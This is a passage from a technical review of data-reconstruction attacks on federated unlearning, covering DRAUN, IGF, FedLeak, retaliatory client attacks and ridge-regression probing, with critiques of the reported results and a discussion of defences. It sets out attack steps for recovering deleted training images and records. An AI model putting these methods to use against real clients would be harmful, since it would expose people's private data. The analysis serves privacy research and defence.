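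This limits what the one-image results imply for the method by Halimi and colleagues. They designed it for hospitals or banks that leave a federation and remove all their data, which could be thousands of examples. DRAUN's SSIM of 0.837 on CIFAR-10 comes from applying their rule to a single image. That result is more relevant to a patient who asks a hospital to remove one scan than to a hospital that leaves the federation.

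Reconstruction quality also drops when the client takes several unlearning steps. Lamri and colleagues tested two and four steps on CIFAR-10, and the reconstructed images got worse with more steps. As with FedAvg, the server never receives the intermediate models. It can simulate them from its dummy images, but early errors in those images also affect the later models. Halimi and colleagues' method normally takes many steps because the client processes its data in batches, so the single-step test favours the attacker here too.

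The attack also worked better on simple networks. On FEMNIST with LeNet, the example reconstructions had an SSIM between 0.95 and 0.98 under all four unlearning methods. Lamri and colleagues found recovery from ResNet18 increasingly difficult, a weakness that DRAUN shares with earlier gradient inversion attacks. (They also tested noise and pruning as defences, which made reconstruction harder but lowered the model's accuracy.)

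### How much secrecy about the rule helps

A client could refuse to tell the server how it unlearns. To see how much this would protect the client, Lamri and colleagues compared the usual version of DRAUN with a version given the exact unlearning rule and its settings. They used Alam and colleagues' mixed rule and showed one image from each dataset.

| Dataset | SSIM, rule unknown | SSIM, rule known | PSNR, rule unknown | PSNR, rule known |
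|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 24.7 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 14.8 | 21.4 |
| FEMNIST | 0.99 | 1.00 | 41.0 | 49.1 |
| MNIST | 0.92 | 0.89 | 31.4 | 30.7 |

Knowing the unlearning rule improved reconstruction on three of the four images and slightly worsened it on the MNIST digit. These differences are hard to generalise because each comes from a single image. The CIFAR-100 image scored only 14.8 decibels when the rule was unknown, while DRAUN averaged 21.9 on ten CIFAR-100 images with the same unlearning method. But the CIFAR-10 image was recognisable whether or not the rule was known, so keeping the rule secret looks like weak protection. In practice, a server would often know the rule, since whoever runs the federation usually supplies the software.

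Some unlearning methods fit neither of the two rules that DRAUN simulates. In second-order unlearning, the client multiplies the deleted gradient, D, by the inverse of the retained data's Hessian, H, so the update is proportional to H⁻¹D. Bertran and colleagues exploited the same relationship in simple models. Lamri and colleagues adapted DRAUN by computing a simulated Hessian from the dummy retained images, and assumed that the server knew the deleted image's label. They showed two recognisable CIFAR-10 reconstructions from a network made only of fully connected layers.

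This test changes the method it is based on. In *Forgettable Federated Linear Learning with Certified Data Unlearning* (2023), the server performs unlearning alone. It estimates the Hessian from the pretraining data and takes the retained clients' gradients from messages they sent during training. No client sends an unlearning update, so the server has none to invert. It would instead have to attack the departing client's old training updates, which it could have done before the unlearning request.

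*FedCARE* (2026) introduces a rule closer to the mixed one. The server gives the client a generator that produces artificial training examples. The client performs gradient ascent on the deleted data, but removes the part of each step that would raise the loss on the artificial examples. If G is the gradient on these examples, the step has the form D − cG, where c depends on how closely D and G align.

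This has the structure of the mixed rule, with artificial data in place of retained data. A curious server might find it easier to attack than the mixed rule, because the server supplied the generator and can estimate G itself. The projection also removes only one direction from a gradient with perhaps millions of entries, so most of the information about the deleted image should remain after one step. But the client takes several steps and draws a new random batch of artificial examples for each one. The server would have to simulate a sequence of models and batches it cannot see, and DRAUN's reconstructions already got worse after two or four ordinary steps.

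## When proof of deletion reveals what was deleted

The attacks described so far use messages that clients send to train or change the model. A federation might also ask a client for evidence that it deleted its data. In the IGF attack by Zhang and colleagues, an auditor reconstructs the deleted images from this evidence. The auditor receives a separate vector for each deleted image and can work on each one individually, so the attack avoids the mixing of examples that made large deletions hard for FUIA and DRAUN.

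### Why a client might have to prove anything

Federated clients often hold other people's data. If a patient asks a hospital to remove a scan from a shared model, the hospital is the client, and neither the patient nor a regulator can see whether it complied. Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, note that European law gives the organisation one month to act, or up to three in complex cases. They propose that independent auditors inspect the evidence and certify the result. They also warn that a malicious client that does its own unlearning could tamper with the model and claim the changes were part of the unlearning.

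In Zhang and colleagues' anti-fraud example, an auditor orders the banks to unlearn outdated transactions but is not allowed to see them, so the banks have to prove the deletion some other way.

### One vector for each deleted example

That something is a gradient difference. For each deleted example j, the client computes the gradient of the loss at the old global parameters w and at the new ones w′, and sends

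Δgⱼ = ∇ℓⱼ(w) − ∇ℓⱼ(w′)

The auditor accepts the proof if the norm ‖Δgⱼ‖ is at most a threshold τ for every deleted example.

In DRAGD and FUIA, the server compared a client's updates with and without the deleted data. Here, both gradients come from the same deleted example but use different models, w and w′. The retained data affects the result only through those models.

In the three-point regression example, an auditor can recover the deleted input from the proof without knowing either model. The old model, (0.875, 0.375; −0.625), fits the deleted example perfectly, so its gradient there is zero. The retrained model, (0.5, 0; 0.5), predicts 1.5 when the target is 3, which gives a gradient of (−3, −7.5; −1.5). The proof is therefore (3, 7.5; 1.5), and dividing the first two numbers by the third gives the deleted input, (2, 5). The same division works for a fully connected first layer with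 a bias, because that layer receives the same input in both models, but it does not work for convolutional image networks.

The example also shows a problem with the auditor's test. After a genuine deletion, the proof has a norm of 8.2. If nobody had changed the model, the two gradients would be identical and the norm would be zero, which passes any threshold. The test therefore accepts a model that forgot nothing and may reject one that forgot the example thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues write that the differences are needed to ensure that an example was in the old model's training data but not in the new one's. A small difference cannot establish that. An upper limit could at most catch unlearning that damages the model, such as gradient ascent that has gone too far.

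### What the cited schemes actually send

Zhang and colleagues cite four works for this kind of proof, but none of them involves a client sending gradient differences for its deleted examples.

*VeriFi* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reverses the roles, so that the server unlearns and the departing client checks. Before leaving, the client selects some of its examples as markers, for instance those whose loss fluctuates most from round to round. It trains its local model to fit them and uploads the result. After the server unlearns, the client tests the new global model on the markers, on its own device, and accepts the unlearning if performance has changed by at least a threshold δ. An unchanged model therefore fails the test, as it should. The client sends no proof to anyone, but the marked update may itself be worth attacking, because the client has just fitted it to its most unusual examples.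 The scheme assumes a trusted server, and *PrivEraserVerify* (2026) criticises it for offering no privacy guarantee.

*Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a model on a data owner's records and must prove to the owner that it has removed one. The company retrains the affected parts of the model inside an enclave, a protected area of memory that can issue a signed statement of which code it ran. The owner receives a short proof and no gradients. The company already has the data, so the method doesn't need to hide the record from it. One of the researchers' concerns is that the company could remove the record from one copy of the model but use another to answer customers.

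*Federated Learning with Blockchain-Enhanced Machine Unlearning* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that records deletion requests on a blockchain, a shared log that no participant can alter alone. When a client requests deletion, a program on the blockchain finds the point before that client's first contribution, and the other clients resume training from there. Clients upload ordinary training gradients, and the program adds noise to them and publishes the results. These noisy gradients are not proofs of deletion, but the log keeps a permanent copy of every one.

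The fourth citation is to an attack by Salem and colleagues on models before and after an update, not to a verification scheme.

IGF therefore seems to attack a form of proof that the researchers devised themselves, though related methods exist. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes TruVRF, a method that uses gradient sensitivity to measure how an unlearned model responds to deleted data. Nguyen and colleagues list analyzing model updates from before and after unlearning as a possible audit, for which an auditor would need much the same records as the server in FUIA. IGF is stronger evidence against a design that developers might be tempted to adopt than against any scheme in use.

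### Training a network to read the proofs

The auditor in IGF has a set of auxiliary images and can collude with the server to obtain the gradient of any image at both models. Zhang and colleagues call this auditor honest but curious, but collusion goes beyond recording what arrives. The attack has four steps:

1. The auditor obtains both gradients for each auxiliary image and subtracts one from the other.
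2. The auditor applies singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions in which these differences vary most, and keeps just enough directions to explain a chosen share of the variation, such as 95%. In one test this reduced each difference from 269,722 numbers to 433.
3. The auditor trains a convolutional network to turn the shortened differences back into the auxiliary images. The training penalises errors in individual pixels and in the features that a second, pretrained network extracts from the image.
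4. When a proof arrives, the auditor shortens each vector in the same way and runs the trained network on it.

Ordinary gradient inversion runs a new search for every image or batch. IGF does most of its computation in advance, training a network for about an hour, and then reconstructs each deleted image in one pass through that network.

The idea of training a network to map gradients directly to images comes from *Learning to Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022). To save memory, Wu and colleagues shortened long gradients by randomly assigning the entries to groups and summing each group. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on their gradient differences, it only halved the length, and the reconstructions were worse than with SVD.

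A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so 433 numbers generally cannot determine all of them. The network must fill in the rest from patterns it learned on the auxiliary images. Photographs contain a lot of redundancy, so the result can still be accurate, but as with DRAGDP's public images, some detail may come from the auxiliary set. The paper does not test this by giving the network proofs from other images and scoring its output against the deleted ones.

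### Results on 1,000 deleted images

The experiments used 40 clients, four of which took part in each of 20 rounds. In the main tests, clients deleted 1,000 examples. The table shows the results after exact unlearning for a plain convolutional network (ConvNet) and the deeper ResNet20.

| Dataset | Network | MSE | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 0.0211 | 17.19 | 0.326 |
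| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 0.0445 | 14.05 | 0.461 |
| CIFAR-100 | ConvNet | 0.0364 | 14.97 | 0.438 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet20 | 0.0391 | 14.56 | 0.427 |

The scores changed little when a client deleted all its data or when clients deleted a whole class. Approximate unlearning was sometimes easier and sometimes harder to attack.

The best result, on CIFAR-10 with ConvNet, has about the same LPIPS as the recognisable DRAUN reconstructions in the earlier table, but a PSNR four decibels lower. A plain image in the average colour of CIFAR-10 would have an MSE of about 0.063, because the pixel values in each colour channel have a standard deviation of about 0.25. ConvNet's error is a third of that, so the proofs clearly carried information about the images. With ResNet20, the error is only about 30% lower than the plain image's, or about 10% lower after approximate unlearning (0.0564). Zhang and colleagues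 describe their reconstructions as high-fidelity, which is hard to accept for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10.

Gradient differences may also be harder to invert than gradients. Wu and colleagues reconstructed a single CIFAR-10 image from its gradient on ResNet20 with an MSE of 0.018, less than half the 0.0445 that IGF reached from gradient differences. The set-ups differ, and Wu and colleagues had 50,000 auxiliary images. But IGF's results stopped improving at around 6,000 to 8,000 auxiliary images, so a larger set would probably not have closed the gap.

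#### Auxiliary images from other classes

An auditor may not have images like the clients', so Zhang and colleagues tested the attack with CIFAR-10 as the clients' data and CIFAR-100, which has different classes, as the auxiliary set. The MSE rose from 0.0211 to 0.0259, PSNR fell from 17.19 to 16.64 decibels, and LPIPS barely changed. The attack therefore doesn't require the auditor to know what kinds of objects are in the clients' images.

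This is still a mild test. Both datasets contain small colour photographs from the same larger collection, and CIFAR-100's hundred classes provide a lot of variety. Wu and colleagues ran a harder test. They split CIFAR-10 in half and trained their inversion network only on the five classes that the clients did not have. The error was very high until they added artificial images with similar frequency patterns, and even then it was 0.015, compared with 0.004 with matching data. The IGF paper also does not explain which labels the auditor used. Computing a gradient requires a label, and a model with ten classes has no label for most CIFAR-100 objects.

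### The claimed 88% reduction in error

Zhang and colleagues report that IGF reduces MSE by over 88% compared with the attack by Hu and colleagues. They copied the older attack's scores from its paper instead of rerunning it, and those scores are inconsistent. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the quoted MSE of 0.233 corresponds to a PSNR of 6.3 decibels, but the quoted PSNR is 13.2. Averaging over the eight images cannot explain the gap, because the lowest MSE for any image, 0.178, would limit PSNR to 7.5 decibels, yet the highest PSNR is 25.2.

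The explanation is in the older paper's appendix, where the formula for MSE contains a square root. Hu and colleagues therefore reported root errors, which have to be squared before they can be compared with IGF's. Their lowest value for approximate unlearning, 0.055, becomes 0.003 when squared, which corresponds to a PSNR of 25.2 decibels. But they list that PSNR under exact unlearning. The other lowest and highest values, and the image numbers listed with them, also match only if the MSE rows for exact and approximate unlearning have been swapped.

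With the rows in the correct order, the average root error after exact unlearning is 0.246. Its square is 0.061, and the true mean squared error cannot be lower than this. IGF's error of 0.0211 is therefore at least about 65% lower. For approximate unlearning, the same calculation gives a reduction of at least about 60%. The PSNR scores, which do not have the scale problem, are consistent with this, since a gain of four decibels means an error about 60% lower. IGF still has the lower error, but by a factor of two and a half to three rather than eight or more.

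The claimed improvement of about 33% in LPIPS, where lower is better, has less support. After exact unlearning, IGF scored 0.326 and the older attack 0.339, an improvement of 4%. After approximate unlearning, IGF did worse than the older attack, with 0.362 compared to 0.319.

The two attackers also have very different information. Hu and colleagues' attacker has a single change in the model's parameters and no auxiliary images. The auditor in IGF has thousands of other images to train on and receives a separate vector for every deleted image. IGF can reconstruct a thousand images at once mainly because the proof has this format.

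### Keeping the length and hiding the direction

The auditor's test uses only the length of each gradient difference, while the attack relies on its direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that the client replace each difference with a random vector of the same length, perpendicular to the original. They call this orthogonal obfuscation, and introduce it after finding that five general defences had little effect on IGF. The client draws a random vector r, with one standard normal number per parameter, and removes the part that is parallel to Δg:

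v = r − (r·Δg / ‖Δg‖²)·Δg

The printed formula stops there, leaving v with the wrong length. Because v has 269,722 entries, its norm will be close to √269,722, or about 519, whatever the norm of the original. The proofs would then either all pass or all fail. To preserve the length, the client must also multiply v by ‖Δg‖/‖v‖. The researchers may have included this step in their code, since the norm stays the same according to the text.

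With the rescaling, the defence should protect the images well. The auditor learns only the norm and that the true difference is perpendicular to v, which gives a single equation in 269,722 unknowns. Wu and colleagues overcame defences such as pruning and noise by training their network on defended gradients, but that would not help here because the random direction contains almost no information about the image. However, the client should send only one such vector per example, because each new one gives the auditor another equation. The paper's only evidence for the defence is pictures in which the reconstructions look like noise, and it gives no scores for them.

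The defence is much less useful for verification. The auditor learns nothing about the deletion from a random direction, so the client could send the norm alone. The auditor cannot recompute the norm without the deleted example, so a client that deleted nothing can make up any short vector and pass. Requiring a large change instead would not help, because the client could make up a long vector just as easily. Nguyen and colleagues warn that tests of an unlearned model generally have this weakness, since a dishonest participant can fabricate the results without running the unlearning algorithm.

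The original vector is harder to fake. An auditor with access to gradients could check whether it looks like the gradient difference of a real image. The auditor could also use the IGF attack to reconstruct the image and see whether it produces the same vector, but this would expose the deleted image.

### When the audit is also an attack

Other audits also use attack techniques. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, lists data reconstruction as one. The verifier tries to rebuild deleted data from the new model, and a match with a deleted example means unlearning failed. Membership inference can also be used to check unlearning. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a malicious verifier could use such tests to extract private information.

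*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) addresses the same conflict in language models. It calls unlearning auditable if a statistic computed from the old and new models separates deleted examples from retained ones. That separation could also reveal which examples were in the training data. The paper proposes strengthening the signal inside the model and suppressing it in the outputs that users see, so that only an auditor with internal access can measure it. This protects against outsiders but would not protect against IGF, where the auditor is the attacker.

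A client could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that it had followed the agreed unlearning algorithm, without revealing anything else about its examples. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) develops a related scheme for a central server. The server publishes a commitment, a short code that binds the server to one training set, and proves that it trained the model on that set. For each deleted record, it also proves to the user that the record is not in the set.

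Nguyen and colleagues rate such proofs as the strongest option but say they take a lot of computation and are hard to scale to large models. Enclaves are faster, but the widely used version that Weng and colleagues describe gives applications only about 94 megabytes of protected memory. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* adds that the provider must either plan the proof system before training or have kept the necessary records.

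A zero-knowledge proof would stop IGF, because the auditor would no longer receive gradient differences. It would not stop DRAUN, because a client that unlearns locally still has to send its changed model to the server. Proving that the client computed the change correctly does not hide the change.

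## What the server must see and know

How much a server can recover from a client's messages depends on what else it sees and knows, which varies widely between published attacks. Most of the attacks described so far rely on messages from the client that deleted its data. *Retaliatory Attacks Against Federated Unlearning via Data Leakage* (Sheng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by an ordinary client, which sees only the global models from before and after the deletion. The client in Quan and Montana's attack also sees only what the server broadcasts, but it sends the server messages designed to reveal more.

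| What the attacker needs | DRAGD | FUIA (images) | DRAUN | IGF | Sheng and colleagues | Quan and Montana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target client's own updates | before and after | every round | unlearning update only | no, but one proof per image | no | no |
| Models | old and new | every round's | sent and returned | gradients from old and new | old and new | every broadcast |
| Number of deleted examples | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
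| Labels | known or inferred | known or inferred | known or inferred | for auxiliary images | no | no |
| Local steps | one | few | few | any | any | none, closed-form model |
| Other data | none (DRAGDP: public images) | none | none | thousands of images | generated records, or own images | own or invented examples |
| No other data changes | at the target client | at the target client | not needed | not needed | few, at any client | none, at any client |

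### Separate updates, counts and labels

In an ordinary federation, the server receives each client's update separately. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, reviewed federated learning studies and industrial software libraries and found that most studies avoid the cryptography that would hide individual updates, because it takes too much computation. When they tested ordinary gradient inversion on summed updates, reconstructions became much worse with two clients, and the attack stopped working with three, which together had processed 576 images. A server attacking a deletion may avoid this problem if the same clients take part before and after, at the same parameters and with otherwise unchanged data, because the other clients' gradients then cancel in the subtraction, as those of the retained examples do.

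The server always has both versions of the global model, and it can usually get the number of deleted examples from the counts that clients report. If a client hides the count and the server searches for too few images, it recovers a blend of images, like the weighted average of two inputs in the regression example.

Labels are often easy to infer. Fan and colleagues add up each class's entries in the last layer's gradient and pick the classes with the lowest totals, since an image's gradient is normally negative for its own class. Gradient ascent reverses the signs, so a server that treats it as ordinary training would pick the wrong classes.

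Auxiliary images are easy to find for everyday photographs and harder to find for rare medical scans. IGF needs them to train its network, though they can come from other classes. For ordinary gradient inversion, they matter less than the quality of the search. Fan and colleagues compared their attack, which uses no auxiliary data, with two that need images resembling the client's. On batches of 16 skin lesion photographs, their attack scored 23.4 decibels and the other two scored 11.8 and 14.5.

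### Other changes to the client's data

Attacks that compare two periods also need the rest of the client's data to stay the same. In the three-point regression example, suppose the client deletes the third point and adds a new one with input (4, 1) and target 2. With all parameters at zero, the new point's gradient is (−8, −2; −2), so the sum after the deletion is (−15, −4; −5). Subtracting this from the old sum, (−13, −17; −6), leaves (2, −13; −1), and dividing the first two numbers by the third gives (−2, 13) instead of the deleted input, (2, 5).

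The reported counts don't help here, because the client has three examples before and after. If the server suspected an addition, it could search for one deleted and one added example together, much as DRAUN searches for retained data alongside the deleted data. But it would have to guess how many examples the client had added.

How often this assumption holds depends on the client. A hospital may train on a fixed archive of scans for months, while a phone collects new photos and messages every day. The experiments on DRAGD and FUIA use fixed datasets, so they don't measure the effect of adding new data.

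Random batches cause the same problem even when the client's data does not change. Many clients compute a gradient on a small random sample of their data in each round. If a client draws 16 of its 200 images, a particular image has only an 8% chance of being in the batch before the deletion. The batches before and after would share between one and two images on average, so the gradients of most retained images would not cancel. If the client instead goes through all its data in each round, every image contributes, but the client takes many local steps, so the server no longer gets an exact gradient.

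DRAUN and IGF avoid these problems because neither compares a client's updates from two periods.

### Gradient inversion under realistic conditions

The first reason for scepticism is the test conditions. DRAGD, FUIA and DRAUN worked best on small batches or single images, none larger than 32 by 32 pixels, and IGF needed a separate vector for each deleted image. Most of these attacks also depend on ordinary gradient inversion. *SoK*, a review of gradient inversion attacks by Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), concludes that they pose "limited threats" in practical systems.

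Fan and colleagues agree that the older attacks do poorly in practice, but argue that a better search can fix much of this. They looked up the settings federated learning projects commonly use and tested attacks under them. Typical batches had 16 to 64 images, and clients usually took either one local step or one full pass through their data. The tests simulated 100 clients and included medical images of 224 by 224 pixels.

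The FedLeak attack changes the search in two main ways. It matches only the half of the gradient entries that are largest in the dummy images' gradient, since these respond most to changes in the images. It also calculates the direction of each step at two nearby points and blends the results, which helps the search avoid overshooting. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 16, FedLeak scored 23.1 decibels, compared with 10.3 for the attack by Geiping and colleagues. With batches of 64, it still scored 19.8.

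The hardest medical images were microscope slides of lung and colon tissue. The table shows PSNR on these slides with batches of 16.

| Local steps | Geiping and colleagues | FedLeak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 8.3 | 14.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 13.6 |

Twelve steps correspond to about one pass through a client's 200 images. At this setting, three volunteers judged that 20.4% of FedLeak's reconstructions clearly showed the same content as the originals, compared with 0.35% for an older attack that also used similar images. A 20.4% rate is a serious leak for medical images. However, on the researchers' own scale, a score between 10 and 15 decibels means that only a small portion of the data is recognisable, so their term "high-fidelity" fits the single-step results better. The scores are also slightly inflated, because the team compared each original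 with the reconstruction most like it.

The left column matters for FUIA because its final step uses the method of Geiping and colleagues, which failed on these slides even with an exact gradient. FUIA's results on eight small images are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on a hospital's scans. A server could replace that method with FedLeak, but it is unclear how much this would help. Fan and colleagues argue that the original image is almost certainly the only one that matches its gradient, because a network has far more parameters than an image has pixels. They say the older searches return noise because they stop before they reach the solution. In one test, the gradients of the older method's images were further from the observed gradient than those of the original images with visible noise added.

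This argument assumes that the server has the correct gradient. FUIA has only an estimate, which includes leftovers from the retained data. A better search would also match those leftovers more closely. DRAGD should gain more from a better search, because its first stage inverts an ordinary gradient. FedLeak's results on batches of 64 suggest that DRAGD's difficulty with many retained images comes partly from the old search method.

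Ju and colleagues wrote that more complex networks are more vulnerable, though their own scores did not support this. FedLeak's results also give the claim some support. On the tissue slides in batches of 32, FedLeak scored 17.7 decibels against a ten-layer ResNet and 18.9 against a 34-layer one. But it did worse on MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, and on a vision transformer.

#### Knowing which reconstructions are right

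The volunteers could identify the fifth of the reconstructions that succeeded because they could compare them with the originals, which an attacker doesn't have. Without the originals, a person can still usually tell a blurred face from noise, but a wrong bank record may look as plausible as a right one.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack whose results the server can verify. The server gives several neurons in the first layer the same weights but different biases. Each neuron then responds only to inputs on one side of a flat boundary, and the boundaries are parallel. The server compares the neurons' gradients to isolate the records between two neighbouring boundaries. An algebraic test shows whether there is only one. If so, the server can calculate that record exactly, including its target value. If there are several, the server places more boundaries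 between them in the next round.

This attack needs only the range of each feature, not a sample of similar data. But the server must send altered parameters, which makes it malicious rather than merely curious. The client must also use its full dataset for a single FedSGD step, and the records must stay the same while the server narrows its search over several rounds. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that such attacks are not a serious threat in practice, because a client can detect the changes by running statistical checks on the parameters before training.

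In a more recent attack, the server only observes an honestly trained network and does not need to alter its parameters. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) recovers 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, with their labels, from one FedSGD round. The server can certify each recovered image without seeing the original. Earlier single-round attacks of this type recovered about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the parameters. The new attack borrows from codes that repair lost data. The receiver of such a code gets mixtures of several pieces, finds a mixture with only one unknown piece, subtracts that piece from the other mixtures, and repeats.

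If a server could do this before and after a deletion, it could compare the two sets of recovered images to see which image had disappeared, without subtracting gradients. Changes in the model's parameters would not matter, and newly added images would appear in the second set. The client would have to use its full dataset each time, since an image missing from a random batch might still be in the client's data. The attack also relies on the exact gradient from a single FedSGD step. Diana and colleagues explain that attacks that calculate inputs directly generally exploit fully connected layers, but most of the networks that FedLeak attacked were convolutional.

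Sceptics are right that most published tests on unlearning use small batches and small images, but batch size and image size are no longer good reasons to expect ordinary gradient inversion to fail. Inversion is still difficult when clients take many local training steps before sending an update, or when the server sees only the sum of their updates.

### Whether exact retraining leaks less

Zhou and Zhu found that FUIA reconstructed deleted images less well after exact retraining than after approximate unlearning. The results for IGF are mixed. The table shows IGF's mean squared error for every setting Zhang and colleagues tested, with exact unlearning first and approximate unlearning second. Lower error means better reconstruction.

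| Dataset and network | Some examples deleted | Whole class deleted | Whole client deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 0.0211 / 0.0218 | 0.0259 / 0.0234 | 0.0206 / 0.0223 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 0.0445 / 0.0564 | 0.0535 / 0.0512 | 0.0435 / 0.0533 |
| CIFAR-100, ConvNet | 0.0364 / 0.0261 | 0.0397 / 0.0298 | 0.0382 / 0.0265 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet20 | 0.0391 / 0.0353 | 0.0474 / 0.0438 | 0.0422 / 0.0362 |

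Exact unlearning was easier to attack in only four of the twelve comparisons, all on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues suggest, for the ResNet20 results on that dataset, that retraining gives clearer gradient differences, while gradient ascent adds noise. This does not explain CIFAR-100, where approximate unlearning was easier to attack in every comparison. Noise is also an unlikely cause because the auditor trains its network on gradients from the same two models that the client uses for its proofs. Any disturbance in those models therefore affects the auxiliary and deleted images alike.

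A mismatch between the two sets of images seems more likely. The old model trained on the deleted images but not on the auxiliary ones, so the two sets may produce different gradient patterns. Gradient ascent then treats the deleted images differently again. The size of the mismatch would depend on how well each model had learned its training data, which could differ between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Nobody has tested this explanation. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since the experiments used one fixed random seed and the smallest gap is 0.0007.

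FUIA's result is easier to explain because approximate methods often put the deleted image's gradient directly into the client's update, whereas retraining leaves the server with only a small difference between two large sums.

An observer who sees only the global models is in the opposite position. Sheng and colleagues trained attack models to sort examples into deleted, retained and never used, based on the predictions of the old and new global models. The attacks worked best after full retraining on all four datasets. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, they were correct 80.4% of the time after retraining and between 76.3% and 78.6% after three approximate unlearning methods. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 65.4% and between 62.5% and 63.4%. With three groups of equal size, guessing would be correct a third of the time. A likely reason for the difference is that approximate unlearning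 leaves traces of the deleted data in the new model, so the old and new models are more alike than after retraining.

Exact retraining protects the deleted data better against a server that inverts unlearning updates, but it can reveal more to someone who compares the finished models. It also puts the retained data at risk, because every remaining client must send a new series of updates, often starting from random weights. Fan and colleagues found that random weights make inversion easier. On the tissue slides in batches of 32, FedLeak scored 19.6 decibels with random weights and 17.7 with pretrained ones. Retraining after someone else's deletion request therefore gives the server another chance to attack a client at the start of training, when attacks work best.

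### What another client can learn

A client can compare the global models from before and after a deletion, but it never sees another client's gradient. Sheng and colleagues imagine a client that resents the disruption from unlearning and wants to retaliate. It tries to rebuild the deleted records and then uses them to make the global model relearn them.

Their attack is designed for tables of yes-or-no features. The Location dataset records whether a person visited each of 446 places or types of place, and Purchase100 records whether a shopper bought each of 600 products. The attacking client works on its own device:

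1. It generates records that the old global model classifies with high confidence, and uses them to simulate several federations with deletions of their own.
2. It trains the attack models on these simulations, where it knows which records it deleted. There is one attack model for each class.
3. It generates more random records and keeps those that the real old model classifies confidently and that the attack model identifies as deleted.
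4. It removes false alarms by giving the attack model the old predictions twice, as if nothing had changed, and then the new predictions twice. A truly deleted record should look retained in the first case and never used in the second.
5. It flips individual features in the remaining records, keeping changes that make the attack model more certain, with a penalty for records that become too similar.

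Sheng and colleagues judge the result by its effect on the model, not by comparing the generated records with the deleted ones. After full retraining on the Location dataset, the global model classified 60.6% of the deleted records correctly, about the same as its accuracy on new data. After the attacker trained on the generated records and sent in its updates, that accuracy rose to 95.0%. On Purchase100, it rose from 57.8% to 97.5%.

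These numbers do not show that the attacker recovered anyone's actual movements or purchases, because typical records from the right classes could also improve the model's accuracy. The model relearned the deleted data less well when the attacker used a simpler method, keeping any random record that the old model classified confidently, so comparing the two models did add useful information. But a score for how many of the 446 features matched a real deleted record would be much better evidence of reconstruction. For images, the paper tests only whether the attacker can recognise a deleted example it already has.

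The attack requires the deletion to cause most of the difference between the two models. If other clients train on new data between the two versions, some of the changes in the model's predictions will come from that data. The attacker doesn't need the server's help or any knowledge of the unlearning method.

#### Probing the server before and after

Quan and Montana's attacker recovers the deleted information much more precisely, but only from one kind of system. In this system, all clients use the same fixed network to turn an image into a list of d features, f. The federation trains only a simple linear classifier on top, using ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large parameters. The server needs just two totals from the retained data:

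S = Σ f fᵀ  and  G = Σ f yᵀ

Here y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The server calculates the classifier W = A⁻¹G, where A = S + γI and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To delete an example, a client sends the example's contribution to the totals S and G, and the server subtracts it, which achieves exact unlearning without retraining.

A client that sees only W cannot work out A and G, because different totals can give the same classifier. For instance, with one feature and one class, A = 4 and G = 2 give W = 0.5, and so do A = 2 and G = 1. The attacker therefore adds a known amount to G and measures the change in W. If it adds 1 and W rises from 0.5 to 0.75, A must be 1/0.25 = 4, and the original G must be 2.

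Suppose the attacker withdraws its first addition, and another client then deletes an example with feature 1 and label 1. The totals become A = 3 and G = 1, so W falls to 1/3. When the attacker repeats the test, W rises by 1/3, which shows that A is now 3 and G is 1. The attacker then subtracts the new totals from the old to get the deleted example's contribution to each, without learning γ.

Each response reveals at most one new direction per class, so an attacker needs at least d/c responses to recover d features with c classes. For 512 features and ten classes, the minimum is 52. In experiments where the attacker could choose its additions freely, 51 responses always failed and 52 always succeeded. When one example is deleted, only one column of G changes, and the server can read the label from the column's position and the features from its contents.

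Bertran and colleagues needed the same kind of matrix for their attack on linear regression and estimated it from public data, whereas Quan and Montana measure it directly. With high-precision numbers and specially designed additions, all 2,220 of their attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 worked, whether the deletions removed single examples, classes or whole clients. When the attacker used only additions made from its own images, it needed more responses but still recovered the label of every deleted example.

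Lower precision greatly weakened the second version. When the server rounded its broadcasts from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers, the attacker recovered 9.8% of deleted labels on MNIST, which is no better than guessing among ten digits, and 36.6% on CIFAR-10. The designed additions still recovered 92% and 100%. Rounding errors hurt the attack more when the deletion is small, because the attacker has to find a tiny change between two large totals.

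The attack also needs the server to send the complete classifier after every change, and the attacker must know how many examples were deleted. No other client can make a change while the attacker is testing. A first attack with designed additions takes 109 responses, and so long a period without other changes would be unlikely in a busy federation. If other clients make changes between the two sets of tests, the attacker recovers only the combined effect of those changes and the deletion.

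Even a perfect attack returns features, not an image. Quan and Montana show a few examples of a network trained on the attacker's own images turning the features back into pictures, but only as an illustration. When someone deletes a whole class or client, the attacker gets only totals over all the deleted examples, which generally do not identify individual examples.

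## Defences and what they cost

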